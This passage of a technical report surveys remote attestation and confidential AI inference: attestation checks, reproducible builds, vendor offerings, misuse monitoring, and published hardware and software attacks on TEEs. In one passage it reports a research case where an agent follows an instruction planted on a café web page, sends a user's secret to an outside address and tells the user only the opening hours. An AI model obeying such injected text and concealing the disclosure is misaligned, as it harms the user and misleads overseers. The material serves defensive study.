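*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists these three checks (signature, measurement and nonce) as evidence that an approved program started in a genuine TEE. They aren't quite enough to protect a secret prompt, because the provider could place an ordinary server between the firm and a genuine TEE. The server could forward the firm's nonce to the TEE, receive a fresh and correct statement, and pass it back. If the firm then sent its prompt over the same connection, the server could read it.

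The public key in the signed statement prevents this interception. The firm encrypts the merger agreement to that key, and the server in the middle can't decrypt it because the private key has never left the TEE. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes designs that bind only a nonce as weak because they lack this protection. When the statement also binds the key, an interceptor would have to extract a private key from the TEE or forge the hardware's signature.

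Some services hand part of the checking to a third party. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements. In one, the customer's software checks the evidence against its own random number, called a nonce. In the other, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. Protection against replay then depends on the token's short lifetime instead of the customer's nonce, so the attestation a customer receives could be a few minutes old.

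### From a hash to readable source code

How much a customer learns from a matching measurement depends on what they know about the program behind it. If the provider publishes only the hash, the customer learns that "something with this hash is running", as Imamura (2026) puts it in *Attestable Audit*. If the provider publishes the finished program, the customer can compute the hash and reverse-engineer the program, which is slow. If the provider also publishes the source code, the customer can read what the program does, but still needs to know that the running program was built from that source.

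A reproducible build links the source code to the measurement in the signed statement. Ordinary build tools insert details such as the time of the build, so two people who compile the same source get slightly different files with completely different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can build the program, compute its measurement and compare it with the signed one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. If one party controls a stage that nobody else can repeat, that party could insert code there.

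The provider can publish the code that runs in the TEE and still keep its model weights secret. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, that code is a general-purpose loader that fetches the encrypted weights into the TEE, decrypts them there and runs them. The same loader can serve many models, so outsiders don't need to review a new program every time the provider releases a new model.

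A provider that wants to keep its source secret can move the checking into a TEE as well. *Kettle* (2026) builds software inside a TEE, whose hardware signs a record of which source went in and which program came out. Imamura adds an audit, in which a public checking tool runs on the secret source inside a TEE and the hardware signs the tool's verdict. If the signed build record and the signed verdict contain the same source hash, the customer can conclude that the running program's source passed the audit, without seeing that source. Imamura's prototype used an existing scanner for security flaws in Python code. A provider could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the customer should specify which audit it wants. No scanner yet reliably finds every way a program might keep a prompt, and for now a careful human reading of published source is stronger evidence.

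### A program that logs prompts and passes every check

The program in this small example handles the law firm's request inside a TEE:

1. Decrypt the request with the private key.
2. Append the prompt to the file `debug.log` on a disk outside the TEE.
3. Run the model on the prompt.
4. Encrypt the answer and send it back.

Suppose the program's measurement begins with 7c1e and the provider publishes 7c1e as the approved value. The firm's software finds a valid signature, the right nonce, a matching measurement and a properly bound key. It then sends the merger agreement, and step 2 stores a readable copy where the provider's engineers can open it. The attestation is still valid, because it only shows that program 7c1e was running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "payload logging by the application itself" among the things its confidential mode does not protect against.

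If the source is public and the build reproducible, a reader will spot step 2. A program is harder to check if it logs prompts only when a setting called `debug` is on, and fetches that setting from the provider's server after it starts. Its measurement is 7c1e whether logging is on or off, so someone reading the source has to notice the setting and ask where its value comes from. The safe designs leave out the logging code or include the settings in the measurement.

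### From running code to nothing kept

With attestation, the customer does not have to check every place the provider could store data. A prompt that arrives encrypted and is decrypted only in protected memory can reach the provider's disks only if the program sends it out. Someone reading the source code therefore has to check only the places where that one program sends data out, and there are few enough to check them all.

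Storage is the most obvious way for prompts to leave the protected environment. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that running software in a protected virtual machine doesn't restrict what it writes to disk or sends over the network. The simplest solution is to give the program no writable storage. If it must write something, it should encrypt the data with a key that exists only inside the trusted execution environment. Encryption alone isn't enough, because a program could encrypt every prompt to a key that the provider holds.

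Logs need separate review because engineers add them for good reasons. A program that never deliberately logs prompts may still include part of one in an error message or crash dump. Safety classifier results also need review because they are derived from the prompt.

The network is the hardest place to prevent data leaks, because the answer has to leave through it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host, and they identify allowing too many destinations as a risk. An agent that searches the web or calls other services has to send out information derived from the prompt.

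Shiina and colleagues showed that an agent in a TEE can still leak a secret. A user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours. Before anything leaves the TEE, their system, CORDE, records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect and the provider can't secretly edit. CORDE doesn't prevent such leaks. It slowed tasks by about 0.5% in their test on an agent benchmark. The same log could cover the excerpts that a provider wants for safety monitoring, so the customer would at least see what was disclosed.

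The encryption keys must also be lost on restart. The provider runs the network, so it can record the customer's encrypted request. If the private key is kept in a storage system, the provider could later release it to a different program and decrypt the recording. Keeping the key only in the trusted execution environment's memory means that nobody can decrypt the recording after a restart. A service that saves conversations needs a lasting key, so the customer has to check which programs can obtain it, now and after future updates.

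A restart also clears any cached arrays computed from the prompt. Inside a TEE the provider's staff can't read these arrays, but keeping them still counts as retaining the customer's data, and without a restart they could last for weeks. The source code will show how long the program keeps them.

Finally, the program must not be able to change after it is measured. A remote login for engineers or an automatic updater would let the provider add logging later. Designers can leave these out, or the system can add each newly loaded file to the running measurement, so that the customer's next check would reveal it.

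If the source code meets all these conditions and the build is reproducible, the customer has good reason to believe that the provider kept no readable copy of this prompt. This also covers training, since a prompt that can't leave the TEE in readable form can't enter a training set. The conclusion still assumes that the reviewers didn't miss a way for the prompt to leave, that no bug lets an attacker take over the program, and that the hardware works as its makers describe. Intel publishes the source code of the software that manages its TEEs, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers must trust Intel to have signed the version it published. Most of the software behind NVIDIA's confidential mode is closed source.

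### One machine, one session

A large service runs on many machines, and a signed statement describes only one of them. If the law firm checks one machine and its next request goes to another, the check provides no evidence about the second machine. The firm can encrypt the request to the first machine's key so that the second machine can't read it. Some services instead share a key among machines so that any of them can read the request. The approved program then has to check each new machine before giving it the key.

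The hardware's signed statement covers only the program running at the time of signing. The provider can later restart the machine with a different build, so the customer's software must check again for each new session and refuse to send the prompt if the check fails. If the provider supplies that software, someone needs to review it too, since it could skip the checks and still show the customer that they passed.

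The evidence does not cover copies made before the prompt reaches the TEE. The firm's own document system may keep a copy, as may a router that handles the prompt in readable form or a gateway at the provider that decrypts incoming traffic and passes it to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the gateway arrangement from end-to-end encryption, in which only the program in the TEE can decrypt the prompt. If prompts had been encrypted all the way to the TEE, the intruder in the largest theft that Moore's team found would probably have copied only ciphertext.

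The same applies to copies made afterwards, for example by an outside search service that the agent used or by the application in which the firm reads the answer. Attestation also doesn't cover prompts that the firm sent last year, before the provider adopted TEEs, or those it sends today to the provider's ordinary service. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where the machine is, which matters because someone with physical access to a machine has more ways to attack it.

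### What confidential mode costs

Hardware isolation causes only a small slowdown on CPUs alone. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports about 2% to 4% on general benchmarks for AMD's chips. Results for language models on GPUs vary widely, even on the same type of chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on an H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and found larger losses. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated relative to the slower, confidential run, which equal losses of about 15% and 17% relative to normal operation.

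*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain such differences. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low overhead figures, but they describe their method in detail and ran each test on the same server with confidential mode on and off.

| Study | Hardware and use | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
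| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, answering prompts | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, answering prompts | 15–17% less throughput; first word arrives 22–28% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200, well-configured software | About 1–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200, standard software | 30–40% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |

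Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode, but each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, confidential mode made a step 2.4 times as slow. When the software bundled the instructions, the slowdown fell to 4%. Traffic between GPUs adds a delay that bundling can't remove, so training, which exchanges a lot of data between chips, still slows down more. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

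## What do today's confidential AI services let a customer check?

Several companies run AI models in protected hardware or plan to, but they offer customers very different amounts of evidence. Some publish every version of the software their servers run, while others have published a design for a service that nobody can buy yet. To compare them, a customer can ask who may read the code, whether a public record lists the versions the servers may run, and whether the customer's own software checks the attestation before it sends anything. The customer can also ask whether the operator could treat one user differently from the rest, where readable text leaves the protected area, and what the operator keeps to detect misuse.

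### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published the most complete design for a confidential AI service. Since 2024, its phones and computers have used Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple builds around its own chips, for AI requests that are too demanding to run on the device.

Apple designed these servers to be stateless, meaning that they use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. As an extra safeguard, a separate security processor picks a new random key for the server's disk at every restart and never saves the old one, so anything a program accidentally left on the disk becomes unreadable.

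Apple's engineers also have no privileged access. The servers have no remote login or debugging mode, even during an outage. They have no general-purpose logging, and only predefined records and metrics can leave them. This removes most of the ways an error trace or crash dump could leak part of a prompt.

Someone who wanted one person's prompts might instead break into a single server and steer that person's requests to it. Apple defends against this by hiding who sent each request, which it calls non-targetability. The device sends its encrypted request through a relay run by another company, which receives the user's network address but can't read the request. Apple receives the request without the address. The device proves it may use the service with a single-use token that Apple signed without seeing it, so Apple can't link the token to an account. Apple's system then picks a small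 group of servers without receiving the user's identity, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

Suppose there are 10,000 servers and 40 of them can read each request. An attacker who controls one server has a 40/10,000, or 0.4%, chance of being able to read a given request. For an even chance, the attacker would need to control about 170 servers, and a break-in on that scale is much harder to hide.

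The last part of the design is a transparency log, a public, append-only record of the software versions a service may run. Without a log, an operator could give most customers one list of approved measurements and give the law firm's software a list with an extra value on it. With a log, the firm's software accepts only values that everyone can see. A single hash summarises the whole log, so the operator can't alter or remove an old entry without changing the hash, and people can compare hashes to find out whether they were shown different logs.

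Apple's devices refuse to send data to a server whose measurement is missing from the log. Apple has committed to publishing the software image behind each entry within 90 days, and researchers can run these images on a Mac. It has released source code for some security-critical parts, but outsiders have to reverse-engineer most of the rest. A build that secretly recorded prompts could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders could inspect it, though Apple could not erase the evidence later. Apple also makes the chips, the server software and the device that does the checking, so a user who distrusts the whole company needs someone to confirm that the device consults the log.

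This design would also have changed the effect of the 2025 court order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that the provider of a private AI cloud can't read users' queries, so a subpoena can't compel it to hand them over. That is right for past queries, but a court could still order a provider to start recording. On Apple's service, any new build that did so would have to appear in the public log before any device accepted it.

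### Meta, Google and TikTok

Meta launched Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. It resembles Apple's design but runs on commercially available processors and GPUs. The app obtains an anonymous credential, connects through another company's relay, and compares the server's attestation with a ledger of approved measurements. A third party keeps the ledger, which makes it harder for Meta to show one user a different list. At launch, Meta said it would let researchers examine the software images and would publish the source code of some components.

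Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on Pixel phones. Before sending data, the phone checks the server's attestation, which can confirm that the server runs a build Google approved, but the public has to trust Google about what that build does with a prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on open confidential AI serving, says Google's assurances are hard to verify because the software is closed source and outsiders have no binary to inspect. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and concluded that it strongly limited the exposure of user data unless Google as a whole decided otherwise. That review is useful evidence for a customer worried about a careless engineer, but it doesn't help much against a deceptive provider.

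TikTok has gone further than Google in publishing code. It released Private Verifiable Compute as open source in December 2025, and anyone can run it in a cloud, on their own premises or across both. *Private AI*, a conference talk by Sun and Guzzo (2026), lists the system's aims as privacy, verifiability and anonymity, and gives a private chatbot as an example. A chatbot usually needs a history, so the design includes storage encrypted with a key the user controls. This differs from Apple's promise because the data still exists, and anyone who obtained the key could read old conversations. The public code can't show which of TikTok's own features use it. To check that, a user needs an attestation from the servers behind the feature.

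### Anthropic's design on paper

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not released a service based on it. Its 2025 white paper with the security company Pattern Labs sets out principles and risks, and *OpenPcc* notes that the paper included no implementation that anyone could deploy. The paper covers only inference, not training or fine-tuning on customers' data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between protecting the customer's data and protecting the model's weights. A system may do one without the other. An AI company might use confidential computing only to stop a cloud host from stealing its model, and customers would learn nothing from this about who can read their prompts. The essay on private AI clouds adds that the two goals can support each other, because a thief who wants the weights would have to break the same protections that guard the prompts.

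Even a system that protects prompts may not let the customer confirm that it does. The white paper treats the customer's ability to audit the software as optional. Without that ability, the customer has to trust the company that owns the model as well as the one that runs the machines. For example, a customer who buys Claude through a cloud platform could be protected from the cloud company but still have to trust Anthropic.

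### Detecting misuse over time

A service that keeps nothing has trouble noticing the attacks that, as Anthropic and OpenAI both point out, show up only across many requests.

A filter that judges each prompt separately can forget it straight away. A filter that looks for patterns needs either the earlier prompts or a running summary of them:

new summary = g(old summary, new prompt)

Either way, something derived from the prompt remains after the answer is sent. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia likewise says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Providers can still choose where to store this information and who can read it.

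Many providers keep customers' text themselves for abuse monitoring. According to documentation collected in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the standard tier on Google's Vertex AI platform keeps it for 90 days, and a 60-day tier applies to certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead leave the text in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. Anthropic planned to release the system in stages and make it fully available later in the autumn.

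OpenAI's Private Safety Processing likewise reads text that stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the underlying text, for example to appeal a decision. In Gogia's summary, Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert.

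Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing the system and that OpenAI planned a wider rollout and a white paper for September. OpenAI has since published the white paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the system is for businesses and does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

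Leaving the records with the customer reduces the conflict between monitoring and non-retention but doesn't remove it. If the customer is the suspected attacker, the suspect holds the evidence. A detector that reads only one customer's records also can't see an attack split between two customers, although OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to catch. OpenAI might compare the alerts from both accounts, but only if each half of the attack was suspicious enough to trigger one.

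Checking the system from outside is also difficult. A program has to read the unencrypted text to judge it, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider computing on encrypted data too immature for large models. So holding the keys helps the customer only if the customer knows which program receives them and what that program sends out. In its August announcement, OpenAI promises that its personnel can't see the text, but it doesn't mention an attestation of the monitoring software that a customer could check. Gogia thinks the architecture is feasible and verification is the hard part.

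Attestation could let the customer's key service release a key only to a program with a published measurement. But a provider will be reluctant to publish its misuse classifier, because attackers could practise against it. As a compromise, it could keep the classifier secret and publish the code around it, which would let out only a category and a severity. With 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, there are 100 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. A page of 2,000 characters takes up about 16,000 bits uncompressed, so sending it out this way would take roughly 2,400 alerts, and a customer who receives a copy of each one would notice. Small leaks would remain possible, because the classifier could secretly raise a single alert whenever a prompt named a particular company.

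OpenAI's own engineers say this work is unfinished. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the company's Private Stack team, argues that attestation and encryption can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. The talk's open problems include appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates look especially hard to measure, because a provider has to change its safeguards as attackers adapt, and outside reviewers have to read each change to the attested code.

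### OpenAI's private inference test

Private Safety Processing covers the monitoring. Private Inference is meant to protect the prompt while the model answers it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company had begun testing it with a small group of business customers. Prompts and responses stay encrypted outside isolated hardware, and OpenAI says others can independently verify that hardware's security. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product page lists the feature as an alpha with a preview for the API. OpenAI has given no date for general release and, according to 凤凰网, has not announced a price.

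"Independently verify" could mean that customers can check the hardware's signature against a hash that OpenAI supplies, which would roughly match what Google offers. If OpenAI also published the code and a transparency log, the service would be closer to Apple's. The test is too new to tell which it will be. OpenAI's ambitions go beyond business customers. One of its job advertisements describes a team working on private inference and storage for ChatGPT, the API and the company's future consumer devices.

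### Smaller vendors

Smaller companies offer businesses more services that they can check than larger ones do. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, offers Model Vault Encrypted, for which the customer runs a small proxy program on its own machines. The proxy checks the attestation and encrypts each request, so Cohere's load balancer, which distributes the requests, receives only encrypted data.

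Cohere publishes the source of the software inside the vault, makes the builds reproducible, and publishes the list of approved measurements as signed releases. On AMD hardware, the proxy accepts a release only if its signature ties it to Cohere's public release process and to a public transparency log. If Cohere wanted one bank's vault to run a build that records prompts, it would have to approve that build in a public release, where other people could find it.

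NEAR AI and Phala run open-weight models in TEEs and publish code that outsiders can compare with the hardware's signed statements (attestations). Public logs keep old attestations and code changes, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day. Venice resells access to such services, passing on the customer's encrypted prompt but handling any data sent unencrypted. Phala routes model requests to confidential AI providers, according to its *Private Inference* page, so a customer needs the attestation of the machine that answers.

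Services that open their software to inspection have received less scrutiny than one might hope. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack, a component that NEAR AI and Phala share. Miller knew of no bug bounty that covered them. Volunteers do most of the checking. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July, dozens in all. Both NEAR AI and Phala nevertheless had security incidents in November. These services are also small, with TEE providers handling at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

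| Service | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders can read | Who checks the attestation | Protection against singling out a user | Readable text and monitoring records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | Images of production builds, some source | The user's device, against a public log | Relay, anonymous tokens, server choice made without the user's identity | Text readable on the device and chosen servers; predefined metrics leave |
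| Meta Private Processing | In use since 2025 | Measurements in an outside ledger; images promised to researchers | The WhatsApp app, against the ledger | Relay and anonymous credentials | Text readable in the app and protected machines; Meta promises to keep no messages |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use since 2025 | Neither source nor binaries | The user's device, against builds Google approves | Relay hides the network address | Text readable on the device and protected servers |
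| TikTok Private Verifiable Compute | Open-source project since December 2025 | Source code | Users and independent reviewers | Aims to separate identity from the request | Can store data under the user's key |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | White paper only | The design | Customer audit is optional in the design | No service to assess | Separate monitoring system keeps text in the customer's cloud |
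| OpenAI Private Inference | Alpha test | No public code reported | Independent verification promised | No details reported | Companion system gives OpenAI the category and severity of alerts |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Offered to businesses | Source code, reproducible builds | The customer's proxy | Public list of approved builds | Text readable at the proxy and in the protected machine |
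| NEAR AI and Phala | On sale | Source code and attestation records | Client software, and auditors later | Public logs of what ran | Resellers see what travels outside the encryption |

### The major interfaces

Most business prompts do not go to these services. Ansari examined the documentation of Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic and OpenAI as it stood on 22 May 2026 and found that none of their model interfaces offered attested inference. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines on which customers can run their own software, but neither had connected that technology to its model service. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI because it largely repackages OpenAI's models.

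OpenAI's alpha test is newer than that documentation, so a few of its customers may now have what Ansari found missing. The standard interfaces of all four companies still appear to lack it. A law firm that sends its merger agreement through one of these interfaces has no signed statement to check, whatever its retention settings.

Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years from routine use and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions, since the technology already works. Even then, its use for oversight would be limited. Ansari considered twelve combinations of adversary, from ordinary users to state-backed companies running the model, and judged attested inference relevant to nine of them and adequate against two.

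## How can a service with valid attestation still expose data?

The merger agreement can still leak even if the law firm's software finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and an approved measurement. Those checks rest on four assumptions: the chip keeps its secrets even from its owner, the signed statement describes the machine at the other end of the connection, the approved program has no flaw that lets an intruder in, and the prompt can't be read outside the protected machine. Each assumption has failed at least once since late 2025. The known attacks on the chips took place in laboratories, while intruders got into live services through ordinary software bugs.

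### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's processor and memory are separate chips, and the data a TEE writes to memory travels between them encrypted. Someone who can open the server can insert an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, and watch or alter the traffic.

Researchers published three such attacks in 2025. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, only read the encrypted data moving to and from memory. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block, and these repetitions revealed enough to work out secret keys. WireTap recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestations, on a machine with DDR4 memory running SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. TEE.fail did the same on Intel machines with DDR5, the memory in current servers, and also recovered a signing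 key from a virtual machine on an AMD chip. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a statement that an approved program is running in a TEE while the prompts go to an ordinary computer.

Battering RAM instead altered the memory traffic, using a board that cost about $50 to redirect memory accesses on DDR4 servers. This let the researchers read protected memory on SGX and bypass attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. DDR5's redesigned command format blocks this technique, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which attacks DDR5 systems by a different method.

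DDRop exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. The processor can confirm that a block of memory is encrypted, but not that it holds the latest value. If the processor writes a new access rule over an old one and the interposer drops the write, the processor later reads back the old rule, which decrypts without an error. Chip designers left freshness out so that encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

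To use the DDRop attack, an attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to insert a board that costs under $200 to build. On Intel's TDX, researchers used it to read a victim's private memory, switch the victim's virtual machine into debug mode, and restore the original data so that the victim saw no sign of tampering. They showed these results only in TDX's default integrity mode. They also overwrote a launch measurement, so a malicious virtual machine could pass a customer's check as a trusted one. DDRop also works against SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX.

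Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that these products are not designed to stop physical tampering. That is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company and fears hackers and other tenants. It is much less reassuring to a customer who wants to check an AI provider, because the provider often owns the machine.

Physical attacks matter if the provider is deceptive or a technician with access to the server room is dishonest, and either could easily afford one. These attacks involve fitting circuit boards to the servers, which a merely careless provider wouldn't do and an intruder working over the internet couldn't. A large service is little safer, because an attacker could use a key stolen from one machine to forge attestations for many unprotected ones until the chipmaker revoked it.

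A server owner who can extract an attestation key from the machine can cheat without Intel's help. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, argues that breaking a TEE takes either a security bug or collusion by the chipmaker. He also argues, probably correctly, that Intel would never risk its reputation to help a small AI provider cheat.

### Attacks by a rogue host

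Two attacks from November 2026, Mior and Skyfall, need no interposer. Both let a malicious host read data inside virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

Mior, by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with the server while it starts, when a security processor on AMD's chip fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The team kept part of the table blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections, turn on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, and read and change the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and AMD's hardware signed reports for the malicious machine that described the harmless software.

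An attacker using Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the researchers count Mior among the attacks that SEV-SNP should withstand. An AI company that runs its own servers controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and its servers contain many graphics cards.

Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, makes a virtual machine fail to start and then reads data the processor left in its cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed. They believe a real attacker could get the timing right without the pause.

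| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | What the researchers achieved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Stole an attestation key | Physical attacks out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Stole attestation and signing keys | Physical attacks out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Read memory on SGX; got around AMD's attestation | Physical attacks out of scope |
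| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | On TDX, read memory and falsified a measurement | Same class of attack as in 2025 |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | AMD SEV-SNP; tested on one Zen 5 chip, Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Read and changed memory; forged attestation reports | Firmware dated 12 August; platform update planned for December |
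| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Read register contents and a disk key | Microcode dated 12 August; platform update planned for November |

AMD's fixes reach a server only when its owner installs them, and the owner may be the company the customer is trying to check.

### Connecting to the wrong machine

A customer's connection may end at the wrong server even if no one has tampered with the intended one. Many confidential services use attested TLS, which adds the hardware's signed statement to standard web encryption. In July 2026, researchers reported that an attacker could silently divert such a connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. They tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack, in which the client verifies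 a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one.

The attack works because attestation doesn't show where a machine is. If the statement includes the encryption key, as in the careful version of the firm's exchange, the attacker must first steal that key from a TEE, which the memory attacks allow a machine's owner to do. An attacker who had compromised one machine could then divert traffic meant for machines that nobody had tampered with.

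The flaw affects products including Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Its public identifier is CVE-2026-33697, and it is rated high severity. A working group at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, is building formal verification into its new standards for attested connections. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a protocol has the intended properties. Such a proof would still assume that the chips protect their keys.

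### The NEAR AI intrusion

In November 2026, an intruder broke into a protected machine at NEAR AI, one of the small providers that run open models in TEEs. The intruder got in through SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models there. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder could run code on one inference server and, on 8 November, could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. The company doesn't say that the intruder read any.

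The confirmed losses came from systems around the server. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the TEE. Two customers' API keys had also appeared in logs. NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed SGLang on all its servers and reported the vulnerability to the SGLang project.

In its report, NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang, but Miller puts more of the responsibility on the company. SGLang has an administrative function that can execute incoming data as code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI never set one, and a second bug, in its own proxy, let outside requests reach SGLang's administrative functions.

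The intruder got in without breaking the TEE. The hardware kept the host out and could correctly attest to the software NEAR AI had published, which was missing a password. A customer who ran every check on 8 November would still have sent the prompt to a machine the intruder had access to.

### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

An approved program can also expose data because of something it loads after the hardware has measured it. Before Meta launched Private Processing, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such gaps. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

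One Meta system read configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to load extra code that sent every message to another server, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The measurement also left out the tables in which the host describes the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have used false entries to invent devices with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration may contain and checks the hardware tables during start-up, so tampering with the tables changes the measurement.

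The auditors also found that the signed statement contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into a single TEE once could have replayed its statement indefinitely to impersonate Meta's service. Meta now includes a number from each connection, which stops replays of old statements but not the live relays in the July research. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly addressed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons.

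Meta paid for this audit and allowed its publication, which speaks well of the company. Still, it is a little alarming that a company with Meta's resources had eight serious vulnerabilities in a system built for this one purpose. Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to have similar flaws.

### Phala's two incidents

Phala had two incidents in 2026 in which the weakness lay outside the protected hardware. In June, an attacker found that some functions of its cloud service did not check who owned a virtual machine, so a user could change another customer's. The attacker replaced a script that runs inside the machine before the customer's software starts, and the new script copied out passwords and keys. A customer noticed the attack before Phala did. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that it affected roughly 100 virtual machines over about a day.

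Phala fixed the bug within about an hour of that report and told affected customers to replace their secrets. The malicious script ran inside the protected machines and could read the decrypted secrets there, even though, as the company points out, the attack didn't affect its TEE hardware or attestation chain.

The November breach, one of the thefts that Moore's planted secrets exposed, involved prompts. Miller writes that the intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported production traffic passing through software in such a mode. Miller argues that the TEE, properly used, should have stopped the theft.

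OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, until 11 November and none afterwards. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Miller lists them as AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, based on a post on X.

### Gateways that see plaintext

A prompt can leak in more places when it passes through a chain of protected machines than when it goes to a single one. Bednar wrote a program that encrypts prompts before they leave the user's computer for Venice, the reseller, and in August 2026 he published an audit of their route. Venice tells customers that only the TEE can decrypt their prompts. Bednar found that this TEE is a gateway operated by Phala. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it over a new encrypted connection to a router, which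 passes it to the machine with the GPU.

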